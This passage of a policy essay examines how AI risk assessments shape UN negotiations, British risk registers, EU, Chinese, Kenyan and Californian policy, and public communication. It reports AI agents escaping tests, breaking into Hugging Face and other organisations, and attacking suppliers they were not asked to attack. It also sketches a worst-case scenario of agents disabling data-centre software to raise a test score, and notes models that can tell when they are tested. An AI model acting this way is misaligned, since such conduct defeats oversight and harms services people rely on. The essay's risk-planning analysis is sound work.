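Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian diplomat who co-chaired the Dialogue, gave a likely reason for the governments' choice when he told UN News that the developers of frontier AI were basically concentrated in two countries and that developing countries feared they might never catch up. Most UN members are developing countries, so a ranking by number of governments gives their concerns great weight. The other groups chose whether to write in, and people who worry about AI safety may have been especially likely to do so. The governments' ranking matters more for the negotiations because only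 governments will agree the text, though neither ranking is a survey of world opinion.

The submissions can't show what governments thought of the Preliminary Report, because the consultations took place before it came out. The General Assembly had also listed the Dialogue's themes before the report, in 2025.

The Co-Chairs published their summary in September. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's digital office, gives the four areas in which they saw views converging:

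- AI's promise for development, if countries weigh opportunities against risks and build their own capacity
- the need for investment and cooperation to reduce the divides in computing power, data and skills
- respect for human rights, especially the protection of children
- international cooperation, with the UN as a place to convene it

None of these areas is specifically about the safety of the most capable systems, which most non-government groups had ranked first. The emphasis is much closer to the governments' ranking. The Co-Chairs also took some of their wording from the Dialogue's mandate, including AI's "social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications", the General Assembly's phrase from the year before. The Panel's members would agree with much of the list, but governments could have written it without reading the Panel's report.

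The summary is also weaker than a declaration because it records what two ambassadors observed, and no government has to accept it. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the ambassadors acknowledged that countries still disagreed about the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance".

### The positions of the United States and China

The United States has opposed international assessment of AI more than any other major power. It voted against appointing the UN Panel's members and did not back the 2026 Safety Report. In September 2025, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that his government rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". Neither the Panel nor the Report gives anyone such control, but American officials may expect scientific findings to become the basis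 for rules, as happened with ozone.

China voted for the Panel and nominated an adviser to the Safety Report. It wants the UN to be the main forum for AI governance, and in 2025 it also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, to be based in Shanghai. The American and Chinese positions both fit Sunstein's account of national interest. The United States has the leading companies and therefore the most to lose from shared rules, while China can win support among developing countries by offering them a larger voice. This does not mean either government is insincere about safety or development.

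Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes how relations looked in July. They improved in September. On the 25th, after President Trump met President Xi, the United States announced that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. According to the American account, both sides had agreed to that name, but China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement the next day. The two countries planned their next exchange for November at the latest.

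The attack on Hugging Face is a much more likely cause of the leaders' talks than the UN Panel's account of it. The attack had been public since July. The Panel's brief on OpenAI's agents, which pointed out that no single country sees enough incidents, came out only four days before the talks, and leaders' meetings take much longer than that to prepare. The Panel could still help by giving both governments a neutral description of such incidents, so neither would have to accept the other's account.

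### Looking for the assessments in the next agreement

The next Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, will be harder than the first because governments will have to negotiate the result, which will probably not be binding. The new Co-Chairs, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. These understandings will feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027.

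As of December 2026, no commitment in an international AI agreement could be clearly traced to a finding in either AI assessment. The declarations and the assessments share subjects, such as misuse, human oversight and unequal access, but governments had named these subjects before the experts reported. Stronger evidence of influence would be a detail that first appeared in an assessment, like the 45% cut in the Glasgow pact, or a decision that governments said they had based on an assessment, as they did in London in 1990.

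The UN Panel could make this more likely by answering a question that negotiators already have. If they want to share information about AI incidents, for example, they will need to know which incidents reveal a wider danger and what data investigators require. The Panel could set out the consequences of different reporting rules without recommending one. It would have to do this early in 2027. If it waits until the week before the May Dialogue to publish its full report, as it did with the preliminary one, governments will have negotiated most of their text without it.

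## Putting AI risk into national strategies and risk plans

Governments can use a scientific assessment of AI risk in national policy even if they cannot agree on AI internationally, but few have a rule that requires them to. Britain has such a rule for climate change, and ministers could adapt much of it for AI.

### Britain's duty to respond on climate change

In the *Climate Change Act 2008*, Parliament created an independent Committee on Climate Change, now called the Climate Change Committee. It advises ministers on cutting emissions and reports to Parliament on their progress. The Act also set up a repeating cycle for adapting to a warmer climate:

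1. At least every five years, the responsible minister gives Parliament an assessment of the risks to the United Kingdom. The minister must take account of the Committee's advice, which is due at least six months before the deadline.
2. The minister then gives Parliament a programme of objectives, policies and timescales that addresses those risks.
3. Every two years, the Committee reports on the government's progress.
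4. The government must answer the points the Committee raises, normally by 15 October of the same year, under the part of the Act headed *Part 2 The Committee on Climate Change*.

Unlike the IPCC, the Committee applies the science to one country and advises its ministers on what to do. In May 2026 it published its latest independent assessment, which includes the Met Office's *CCRA4-IA Technical Report* (2026) on the risks and opportunities for the UK. Ministers will use the independent assessment to write the next official risk assessment.

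Unless they have to respond, ministers can thank the experts for a report and never mention its findings again. A duty to respond sets a deadline and puts the government's reasons on record, where the opposition and the press can use them. After the Climate Change Committee's June 2025 report on emissions, for example, the UK government set out what it planned to do about each of the 43 country-wide recommendations. Ministers can still reject every recommendation, so elected politicians keep the decision.

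The duty to respond also leads ministers to commit to a deadline before they have an answer. A week after the Committee's 2025 report on adaptation, a member of the House of Lords asked what the government would do. The minister promised a formal response in October, "as required by the Climate Change Act" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The *Government response to the Climate Change Committee 2025 adaptation progress report* (2025) came out on 29 October, two weeks after the usual date, though the Act allows ministers to extend the deadline by order.

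*The influence of climate change advisory bodies on political debates* (Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan, 2021) examined every mention of the Committee in Parliament from 2008 to 2018. It found that all the major parties used the Committee's analysis, often to hold the government to account, and that the Committee's influence grew over time. The study covers the Committee's work as a whole, so it cannot show how much of this influence came from the duty to respond. Advice can matter less in other political systems. In Denmark, parties settle climate policy in agreements with one another, and the climate council seems to have had little influence, according to ScienceBrief's *Independent expert advisory bodies facilitate ambitious climate policy responses*.

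A government can also respond on time and do very little. In 2023, the Climate Change Committee called the previous ten years "a lost decade" for adaptation (Water Magazine, *Striking lack of climate preparation from Government, warns Climate Change Committee*, 2023). Two years later, it found that the "vast majority" of the government's adaptation plans had made virtually no progress (techUK, *Government responds to the Climate Change Committee's 2025 report on climate adaptation*, 2025).

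The Committee has a stronger position on emissions than on adaptation, because the Act sets legal limits on emissions and anyone can compare the total with the limit. Neither adaptation nor AI has such a number, so a duty to respond on AI would probably work only if ministers also had to set measurable goals.

No government appears to have a legal duty to respond to either AI assessment. Britain could create one with a short law requiring ministers to state within six months whether each main finding applied to the country, which department was responsible and what it would do. Britain would also need a body to turn international findings into national advice, as the Climate Change Committee does for climate. The AI Security Institute has the expertise, but it is part of a government department, so Parliament would be relying on ministers' own staff to criticise them.

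### Turning a finding into a risk entry

Britain already has a place for such advice in the National Risk Register, a list of serious risks that officials score by likelihood and impact. It is the public version of a classified assessment. The UK government published its *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) on 14 July. The register covers 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios, according to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

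The table shows the current likelihood bands, with the example impact bands from the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025).

| Score | Likelihood | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Above 25% | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions |

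Likelihood is the chance that the scenario happens at least once within two years for malicious risks, such as terrorism, or within five years for accidents and natural hazards. Officials rate impact on seven dimensions, including essential services, security and the environment, and combine the ratings into one score.

To move a finding from an assessment into a risk register, officials have to choose the finding, adapt it to national conditions, write a scenario, score it, name a responsible ministry, choose indicators and triggers, fund a response and set a review date. The following example goes through these steps for Britain.

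The United Nations panel writes in its executive summary that "reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems are lacking". This finding is a good choice for a risk register because the possible harm is severe and a government can do something about it. But it describes a missing safeguard rather than an event, which is what a register entry has to describe.

To judge where in Britain an AI agent that ignored its instructions could do serious damage, officials would need to know which hospitals, banks, utilities and data centres let agents change live systems, and how quickly staff could cut the agents off. Ministers can already order public bodies and utilities to report on how climate change affects their work. A similar power for AI would let them collect this information. Until Parliament grants one, officials could start with a voluntary survey.

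**The scenario.** British planners use a "reasonable worst case", the worst plausible version of a risk after they have excluded highly unlikely extremes. This one extends the attack on Hugging Face:

> During a security test abroad, a developer's AI agents escape the test network and use stolen passwords to enter a British data-centre company's systems. While looking for information that would raise their test score, they disable the software that manages customers' servers. Several hospitals and a police force lose access to their records for four days. The developer stops the agents after 36 hours, but engineers need three weeks to make sure no hidden access remains.

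Officials can base the impact score for an AI incident on a similar entry in the risk register. The 2026 register has a new entry for a cyberattack on data centres. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes it as "moderate", with up to 200 deaths and a cost of hundreds of millions of pounds. A hospital without its records has much the same problems whether a criminal or an AI agent caused the failure. If, for illustration, 50 people died because of delayed treatment and the cost was £600 million, the impact score would be 3.

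The likelihood is much harder to estimate. The example uses an invented score of 3, which means a 1–5% chance in two years. Nobody has the evidence to defend that score, and an entry that reflected this uncertainty would show a range from 0.2% to 25%.

*The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) explains that each risk in the British system belongs to a lead department, which assesses it and makes sure that plans exist. The obvious choice for AI risk is the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which includes the AI Security Institute. But DSIT also promotes the AI industry, so it may be tempted to score the risk low. Expert panels with independent chairs already review the scores in the register, and the AI entry would need a particularly tough panel.

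**Indicators and triggers.** Useful indicators would be the number of confirmed escapes from tests, the share of essential services that let agents change live systems, and the results of the Institute's tests. Officials should agree the triggers in advance. A confirmed entry into the systems of a British essential service would be a better trigger than a single escape anywhere in the world, because several escapes happened in 2026.

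Funding should pay for specific work, such as tests of whether operators can shut AI agents out, and somebody should check every year whether the work was done. The UN Panel has to present its next findings in May 2027, so a review that July could use them.

| Part of the entry | Illustrative content |
|---|---|
| Risk | AI agents escape a developer's control and disable a British data-centre company |
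| Likelihood | 3 (1–5% in two years); plausible range 2 to 4; very low confidence |
| Impact | 3 (50 deaths, £600 million) |
| Lead department | DSIT, with the health department and the Home Office |
| Indicators | Confirmed escapes; agents with access to live systems; AI Security Institute test results |
| Trigger | Agents enter a British essential service: emergency review within 14 days |
| Response | £20 million over two years for shutdown exercises, backup records and tests of control methods |
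| Next review | July 2027, or after a trigger |

Every score, cost and date in this entry is an example, not an official estimate.

### Where the scores stop working

The same annual risk can get a different likelihood score depending on the period assessed. If the chance of the scenario is 2% each year, it is about 4% over two years, which scores 3, and nearly 10% over five years, which scores 4. Officials use two years for malicious risks because attackers change their methods quickly. An AI agent that breaks into a data centre during a test has no human attacker behind it, so it would count as an accident and be assessed over five years. But AI changes at least as quickly as attackers' methods do, so two years makes more sense.

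Test results don't provide the missing probability either. In September 2026, The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* that the AI Security Institute had tested an early version of OpenAI's model with some of its safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model attacked software suppliers it had not been asked to attack. An older OpenAI model did so in 6.3%. The increase is a good reason to worry and would be a useful indicator. To turn it into a two-year likelihood for Britain, officials would also need to know how often companies run such models, how well the disabled safeguards work, and how many attacks would reach an essential service. The Singapore AI Safety Institute still lists methods for assessing the risk of loss of control among the subjects that need research.

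Planners could ask experts instead, but the answers can be hard to use. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey in which experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% probability of causing catastrophic harm within five years if current trends continued. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion. On the British scale, a 10% chance scores 4, the same as the next pandemic. The 18 risks are surely not independent, because one failure could count under several headings, but if they were, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be at least 85%. A loss of $100 billion spread across the world might cost Britain only a few billion, yet a planner who copied these figures into the register would fill its most serious category with AI risks that have never happened.

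The impact scale has the opposite problem, because it stops at 5. Officials recently raised the score for a failure of the drinking water supply to 5. A permanent, worldwide loss of control over AI would be far worse but could not score any higher. Planners would probably not score it at all, because they leave out highly unlikely extremes before they write a scenario.

One detailed scenario can also make planners too sure about what is coming. Before 2023, Britain based its pandemic scenario on an illness like influenza, which did not match the Covid-19 pandemic that began in 2020. The government has since begun using several different scenarios for a single risk. For AI, it could add a scenario with no dramatic event, in which staff gradually forget how to do their work without AI agents.

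These problems explain why the British government treats AI as a chronic risk, one that does its damage gradually, rather than an emergency. In the 2025 register, it wrote that the usual scoring works less well for such risks. Older official guidance, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), told departments to describe a chronic risk as an increase or decrease over a set period. For loss of control, that might be a rise in the share of essential services that let agents change live systems, from one in ten to four in ten within two years, while nobody has a reliable way to test the agents. Officials could measure this without estimating the chance of a disaster. But a gradual trend has no emergency plan, and the attack on Hugging Face was sudden, so Britain needs both chronic and emergency entries for AI.

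The scores are not enough to set the budget. Counting only money, a £600 million loss has an expected cost of £1.2 million if its probability is 0.2%, which would make the £20 million programme far too expensive, and £150 million if its probability is 25%, which would make it a bargain. The better argument for the programme is that backup records and shutdown exercises also help against criminals and faulty software updates, for which officials have much more evidence. This follows the register's principle of planning for consequences that many risks share. The argument doesn't cover research on control methods, which does little to reduce other risks. Ministers would have to fund that research because they judge the danger from AI to be serious.

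### What Britain, the EU, China and Kenya do now

In February 2026, a member of the British Parliament asked whether the next register would include loss of control. Dan Jarvis, the minister responsible, replied that AI was already in the government's analysis of chronic risks, and that DSIT had its own AI risk register, which included loss-of-control scenarios (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He did not say how likely officials thought these scenarios were or what they would do about them. In March, a DSIT minister added that the government was preparing for "the possibility of very rapid progress", according to Parallel Parliament.

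British officials have therefore thought about the risk, but hospitals and data-centre companies cannot plan around scores they have not seen. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed scenario could help an attacker. Elsewhere in the register, the government groups sensitive risks and publishes an average score, and it could do the same for AI.

Britain is one of the few countries that run their own tests of the most capable AI models, which it does through the AI Security Institute. But the institute relies on developers to give it access voluntarily, and it cannot order a company to fix the problems it finds.

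The European Union has more legal power. Its AI Act creates a scientific panel of independent experts, who can send a "qualified alert" to the European Commission if they suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU. They must support the alert with facts and reasons. The Commission can then demand documents, test the model and, if necessary, require the company to restrict or withdraw it. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models must always assess the risk of losing control of their models.

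An alert has to identify a particular model, so a general finding that control methods are lacking would not be enough. The experts could use the finding as background and add test results for that model. The Commission doesn't have to act on an alert. In British climate policy, by contrast, ministers must answer the Committee, but the Committee cannot start an investigation. A government that took AI seriously would want both a way for experts to prompt an investigation and a duty to answer them.

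In February 2025, China's leaders issued a revised national emergency plan that lists AI security among the dangers officials must prepare for. That September, a national standards committee published the second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, voluntary guidance that covers the possibility that people could lose control of advanced systems. China does not appear to publish likelihood scores as Britain does, so outsiders cannot tell how its officials rank loss of control against, say, fraud. But unlike a chronic risk analysis, an emergency plan at least specifies for local officials who is in charge when something goes wrong.

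Most countries are in a weaker position than any of these. The United Nations panel, using figures from the UN's trade and development agency, reports that fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. It adds that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the main discussions on AI governance. Countries that have a strategy may still lack a risk plan, since many strategies are mainly about skills, investment and data centres.

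Kenya published a national AI strategy in 2025. It has little capacity to test frontier models itself, but it belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes and can draw on other countries' work. In 2025, members of the network jointly tested models in ten languages, including Kiswahili. Such tests can show whether a model's safeguards hold in a language Kenyans use, but not what would happen to Kenya if an AI agent failed.

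For that, Kenyan officials would have to adapt the British example. Most Kenyan adults use mobile money, so a failure at a payment company could stop people buying food within hours. The agents and the company that built them would almost certainly be abroad, so Kenya could not switch them off. Its plan would need a contact at each major developer, a way to disconnect foreign services, and an arrangement for shops and clinics to keep working without phones, none of which requires a laboratory.

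### California's expert report and the law that followed

California is the clearest case so far of an expert report on AI changing a law. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm. He instead asked a group of experts to advise the state. The computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Chayes led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who runs the Carnegie Endowment.

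The final *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published on 17 June 2025, argued for more transparency from developers, protection for whistleblowers, a system for reporting incidents, and outside assessment of risks. At that time, a new bill, SB 53, included whistleblower protections and plans for a public computing centre but required little else of developers. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, amended it in July to add transparency and incident reporting, and credited the experts' recommendations. Newsom signed it on 29 September. The legislature names the expert group and endorses its principles in the law's opening findings.

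Under the law, large frontier developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, which include a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Fines can reach $1 million per violation.

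The timing makes this strong evidence, because the bill lacked two of the experts' main ideas before their report and contained them three weeks later. Legislators did not adopt everything, and the final law does not require independent audits. The experts also had an unusual advantage, because the governor who had asked for their advice would decide whether to sign the bill. He had no legal duty to respond to the report, but vetoing a bill based on it would have been embarrassing.

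The International AI Safety Report had a smaller, indirect part in this. The California experts cited it and used its three categories of risk. Bommasani, who has argued for a scientific consensus led by NeurIPS, was a lead writer of the California report and had also worked on the Safety Report. Ideas can reach a law this way, through people and national reports, but California might have acted the same way without the Safety Report.

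Elsewhere, citations are harder to find. Jarvis gave his answer three weeks after the 2026 Safety Report came out and did not mention it. The discussion of AI in the Cabinet Office's July report on resilience does not name either AI assessment, nor does the technology section of the guide to the risk register. Bengio helped lead the drafting of the EU's code of practice, so the drafters certainly knew the Safety Report's arguments, but they might have reached the same conclusions without it.

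Counting citations can overstate or understate an assessment's influence. A minister may cite an assessment to support a decision they had already made, or rely on one in a private briefing and never mention it. Looking for a change that followed a report, as in California, is therefore better.

### Reports compared with incidents

British risk planners often learn more from events than from reports. The government says it added "digital resilience failure" to the 2026 register because of the worldwide IT outage of July 2024. It also added an attack on water systems after reports of real attacks, and drew on the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal when it reassessed power cuts. Officials published the register two days before Hugging Face disclosed that AI agents had broken into its systems, so the next edition will show whether that incident leads to similar changes.

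The United States responded faster. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during badly configured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, according to Axios. In mid-September, President Trump said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Two weeks later, on 29 September, he and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. AP reported that the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety.

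The American government had supported neither AI assessment, so neither is likely to have persuaded it. The incidents are a much better explanation, but an incomplete one. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had agreed. The companies may have preferred a voluntary accord to a law.

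The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry is weaker evidence. Reuters reported on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. According to Axios, the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so the disclosure cannot have caused it.

The accord came 75 days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, slightly less time than it took for California's law to follow the experts' report. But nobody can enforce the accord in court, whereas California can fine a company that breaks its law. The incidents made politicians act but gave them no carefully prepared measure to adopt. In California, the experts had spent months working out which measures would help, and a senator already had a bill to put them in.

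An incident can also show planners gaps in the law. California counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes injury or death, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face are not known to have hurt anyone. The law might still cover such a case if the agents had deceived their developer to get around its controls, but not if they did so in a test designed to provoke that behaviour. The UN Panel's September brief gives ministers good reason to define incidents more broadly.

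Governments should prepare for AI risk before an incident persuades people that they need to. The attack on Hugging Face was a warning that did limited damage, and its targets could recover. The reasonable worst case would do much more harm. A country that already has a plan can use a small incident to get funding for it approved.

### Whether risk planning takes resources from development

Many developing countries object that this work serves rich countries' priorities. They argue that a ministry with five AI specialists cannot assign two of them to work on escaped AI agents when schools lack computers and farmers lack weather forecasts. People will certainly suffer if those services don't improve, while a disaster caused by escaped agents may never happen. The objection is also political, since foreign experts and donors may push a government towards the risks that interest them.

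The objection is right about elaborate planning for frontier risks. A country that cannot inspect a frontier model gains little from making its own estimate of how likely the model is to escape, particularly when British officials, who have a testing institute, cannot defend such an estimate either. It should use other countries' estimates and spend its time on harms it can already observe, such as fraud in local languages and mistranslated medical advice.

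The objection is much less convincing against risk planning in general. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a paper for the American research institute RAND, argues that resilience and risk management should be core parts of a competitive national AI strategy. The paper is about competition between nations, but a similar argument applies to development. A clinic that relies on an AI system loses the benefit whenever the system fails, and patients may not come back after one bad experience.

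Officials need much of the same information to plan for AI failures as they do to spread successful AI projects. In both cases, they have to find out who uses AI, for what, and who can take over when it stops working. AI screening for eye disease worked in India because clinics could treat the patients it found, and a risk planner would have asked about those clinics at the start.

The sensible compromise is a small plan built around services people depend on. In Kenya, a plan for a week without mobile money would help whether the outage was caused by a faulty update, a criminal attack or an escaped AI agent, so officials could write it without deciding which was most likely.

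## Informing the public

A plan for coping with a week without mobile money works only if shopkeepers and their customers know about it, and voters will not keep paying to prevent a danger they have never heard of. But very few people read scientific assessments, and most learn of the findings from a headline, a politician or a friend.

### Awareness, accurate belief, trust and support

Experts who want to "inform the public" may have any of four aims. Awareness means people have heard of a finding. Accurate belief means they understand it, including how sure the experts are. Trust means people are willing to rely on the experts who produced it. Support means people want their government to adopt a particular policy.

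The UN Panel found that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous AI systems are lacking. A nurse in Manila may know of this finding from a headline but think that scientists are predicting a catastrophe. Her brother may read the Panel's summary and understand it, but dismiss it because he distrusts the United Nations. A neighbour may understand the finding and trust the Panel, yet oppose new rules because she expects them to protect foreign companies from local competitors. The neighbour's husband may want strict rules simply because he dislikes technology companies, without knowing that the Panel exists.

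Support for a policy depends on people's values, who pays, and whether they expect their government to carry it out well. An assessment cannot settle any of these. A body that is not allowed to recommend policies should not try to win support for them either, but it can reasonably try to raise awareness and help people form accurate beliefs. Trust in experts is worth having only if they deserve it, because people would be worse off if a campaign led them to trust a carelessly checked report.

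### Telling people that climate scientists agree

At least 97% of climate scientists have concluded that people are changing the climate, but much of the public thinks they are more divided. *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2015) tested whether correcting this mistake changes people's other views. The researchers asked 1,104 Americans to estimate the percentage of scientists who agree, and to rate their own beliefs, worry and support for public action from 0 to 100. Participants in the treatment groups then saw one of 11 versions of the consensus message, such as a sentence, a pie chart or a metaphor, and everyone answered the questions again.

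The message raised people's estimate of scientific agreement by 12.8 points compared with the control group. According to the researchers, this estimate acts as a "gateway": it changes what people believe about the climate and how much they worry, and these changes then increase their support for action. Their published coefficients show how much of the effect reaches the end of the chain. A rise of 12.8 points in perceived agreement adds about 1.5 points to the belief that climate change is happening, 1.9 points to the belief that people cause it, and 1.3 points to worry. Each of these has its own effect on support:

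(1.5 × 0.08) + (1.9 × 0.08) + (1.3 × 0.19) ≈ 0.5

A large correction of one fact therefore raises support by about half a point on a 100-point scale. The researchers reply that participants saw a single message once, and that a campaign would repeat it through many trusted people.

Van der Linden and colleagues found that messages about scientific agreement did not backfire. Republicans responded more strongly than Democrats, perhaps partly because their first estimates of the agreement were lower. Critics had argued that years of such messages had barely changed public opinion, and that they might even backfire because people reject facts that threaten their political identity. Van der Linden and colleagues concede that an experiment may overstate the effect, since people outside it also hear the opposite message. *The gateway (mis)belief model* (Logemann, Rode and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed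 two American studies and found that misinformation has the opposite effect through the same steps, lowering perceived agreement and then support for action.

Dan Kahan of Yale University made a more damaging criticism in 2017, when he reanalysed the 2015 data. He reported that people who saw the message did not differ significantly from the control group in their beliefs about the climate or their support for action, and argued that the statistical model had hidden this. Van der Linden and other researchers responded in 2019 with a replication on 6,301 Americans, which again supported the chain.

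*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest test so far, with 10,527 participants. It reports effects as *d*, the difference between two groups measured in standard deviations. The last column of the table converts *d* into a probability, assuming that answers follow a normal distribution. In that column, 50% would mean that the message had no effect.

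| Outcome | Effect of the 97% message (*d*) | Chance that a random person who saw it scores higher than one who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of scientific agreement | 0.47 | 63% |
| Beliefs about climate change | 0.06 to 0.10 | 52–53% |
| Worry | 0.05 | 51% |
| Support for public action | No direct effect found | About 50% |

Even the effect on worry is doubtful, because its confidence interval includes zero. Another version of the message added that 88% of surveyed IPCC authors consider climate change a crisis, but it worked no better. Both versions had larger effects on people who leaned right or distrusted climate scientists, so the fear that such messages backfire again looks exaggerated.

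The samples were not representative. Researchers recruited participants online, 68% of them had a degree, and the number per country ranged from 9 in Lebanon to 634 in Germany. Still, the results fit earlier studies. Telling people that scientists agree is a cheap and reliable way to correct mistaken beliefs about how much they agree, but a poor way to win support for a policy. This is disappointing for campaigners but close to what an assessment body's job requires.

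### How readable the summaries are

Most assessment findings are written in language that is harder to repeat than a percentage. In 2016, Ralf Barkemeyer and colleagues found that the IPCC's summaries for policymakers were very hard to read and had hardly improved since 1990, while newspaper coverage of them had become easier to read and more emotional. In a 2021 study, Wändi Bruine de Bruin and colleagues interviewed 20 Americans about terms that climate experts use. The interviewees had the most trouble with "mitigation", the subject of an entire IPCC working group.

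One common measure of readability is the Flesch score:

206.8 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

Higher scores mean easier text. Plain English usually scores 60 to 70, and anything below 30 suits university graduates. The United Nations panel's sentence "Reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems are lacking" has 12 words and 27 syllables, so it scores about 4. A possible rewrite, "No one has a sure way to keep control of AI systems that act on their own," has 17 words but 20 syllables, so it scores about 90.

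The formula counts syllables and cannot detect a change of meaning, so someone who knows the subject has to check every simplification. The Panel's members wrote about "highly" autonomous systems, but the rewrite could also describe a robot vacuum cleaner. "Almost entirely on their own" would be closer to the original and only slightly harder to read.

### Where experts disagree

*Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* recommends emphasising a scientific consensus "when a scientific consensus exists". There is no such consensus about loss of control over AI. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 about the chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. In one version of the question, the median answer was 5%. A campaigner could truthfully announce that half of AI researchers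 see a chance of 5% or more, and an opponent that half see a chance of 5% or less, but neither statement would tell people what scientists agree on.

Telling the public honestly that experts are divided may make people less convinced of a risk. *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* describes an experiment in which some participants read that 97% of scientists agreed and others that only 63% did. It concludes that people's beliefs about both climate change and genetically modified food shifted with the agreement they perceived. Experts who report a split over AI should therefore expect some readers to worry less, even though a 5% chance of disaster would be alarming. This is a reason to explain why a small probability can matter, but it does not justify hiding the split.

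The Panel's co-chairs have sometimes claimed more agreement than they had. At the launch of the Preliminary Report, Maria Ressa called its contents "the minimum we all agree on", according to the UN's automatic transcript. But the members state in the report's disclaimer that nobody is expected to endorse every point. If a member later dissents in public, journalists will quote Ressa's words against the whole Panel.

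Consensus messages could still work for narrower AI findings. Few researchers seem to dispute that some models can recognise when somebody is testing them. A message such as "Experts agree that current tests can be fooled, but disagree about how dangerous this is" would give people true information about both the evidence and its limits.

### What people already think about AI

In early 2025, the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, asked adults in 25 countries how they felt about the growing use of AI. Across these countries, a median of 34% were more concerned than excited, 16% were more excited than concerned, and 42% felt both equally. About half of adults in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited, compared with 16% in South Korea. The survey took place more than a year before AI agents attacked Hugging Face, so concern may have grown since.

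Pew also surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 American AI experts in 2024. Among the public, 51% were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 15% of the experts. But 58% of the public and 56% of the experts worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. A campaign to make experts more worried about AI, or the public less worried, might therefore not change what either group wants from government.

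Some critics argue that warnings of AI catastrophe distract people from the harm AI already does, such as discrimination and false information. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, who read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. Present harms worried people more than catastrophe throughout.

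The experiment is good evidence against the idea that each person has a fixed supply of worry, but much weaker evidence about institutions. A newspaper has one front page and a parliament has limited time for debates, so warnings of catastrophe could still displace other subjects there. The experiment also measured people's views right after they read the headlines, when any effect is likely to be strongest.

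No published experiment appears to have tested how reading either AI assessment affects people's opinions. A useful experiment would give some participants the Panel's executive summary, others a news story about it, others the co-chairs' statements, and the rest an unrelated text. Researchers could then ask participants what the Panel found, how sure it was, whether they trusted it and which policies they supported, and repeat the questions a month later. The experiment would cost little compared with producing the report.

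### How the Preliminary Report became news

The Panel's members begin their executive summary by promising a "balanced" analysis, which they define as evaluating data "without undue bias towards optimism or pessimism". They describe benefits for science, health and education before the risks. Midway through the summary, they write that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but they give no probability.

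Readers of the press release from the United Nations (2026) read about the danger much sooner, because it opens with a warning that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. In it, Yoshua Bengio says that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as it becomes more capable. This is compatible with the summary, but the same is true of many technologies, so it reveals little about how likely a catastrophe is. Ressa went further and called the risks to societies, security and "our species" too high. The members never mention the human species in their summary, and "too high" is a judgement about how much risk people should accept.

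The co-chairs also published a joint message. Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance* quotes them as saying that the world faces risks "whose magnitude is grossly underestimated" and that AI is becoming "a weapon and a tool of domination". The Panel had not estimated the overall size of the risks, so it had no figure to support the claim that they are underestimated.

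At the launch, Ressa spoke of opportunities in science, education, healthcare and agriculture. But she offered reporters "3 headlines" about risk: the pace of AI was not slowing, power was concentrating and control was not guaranteed. Reporters writing short articles on tight deadlines had good reason to use them.

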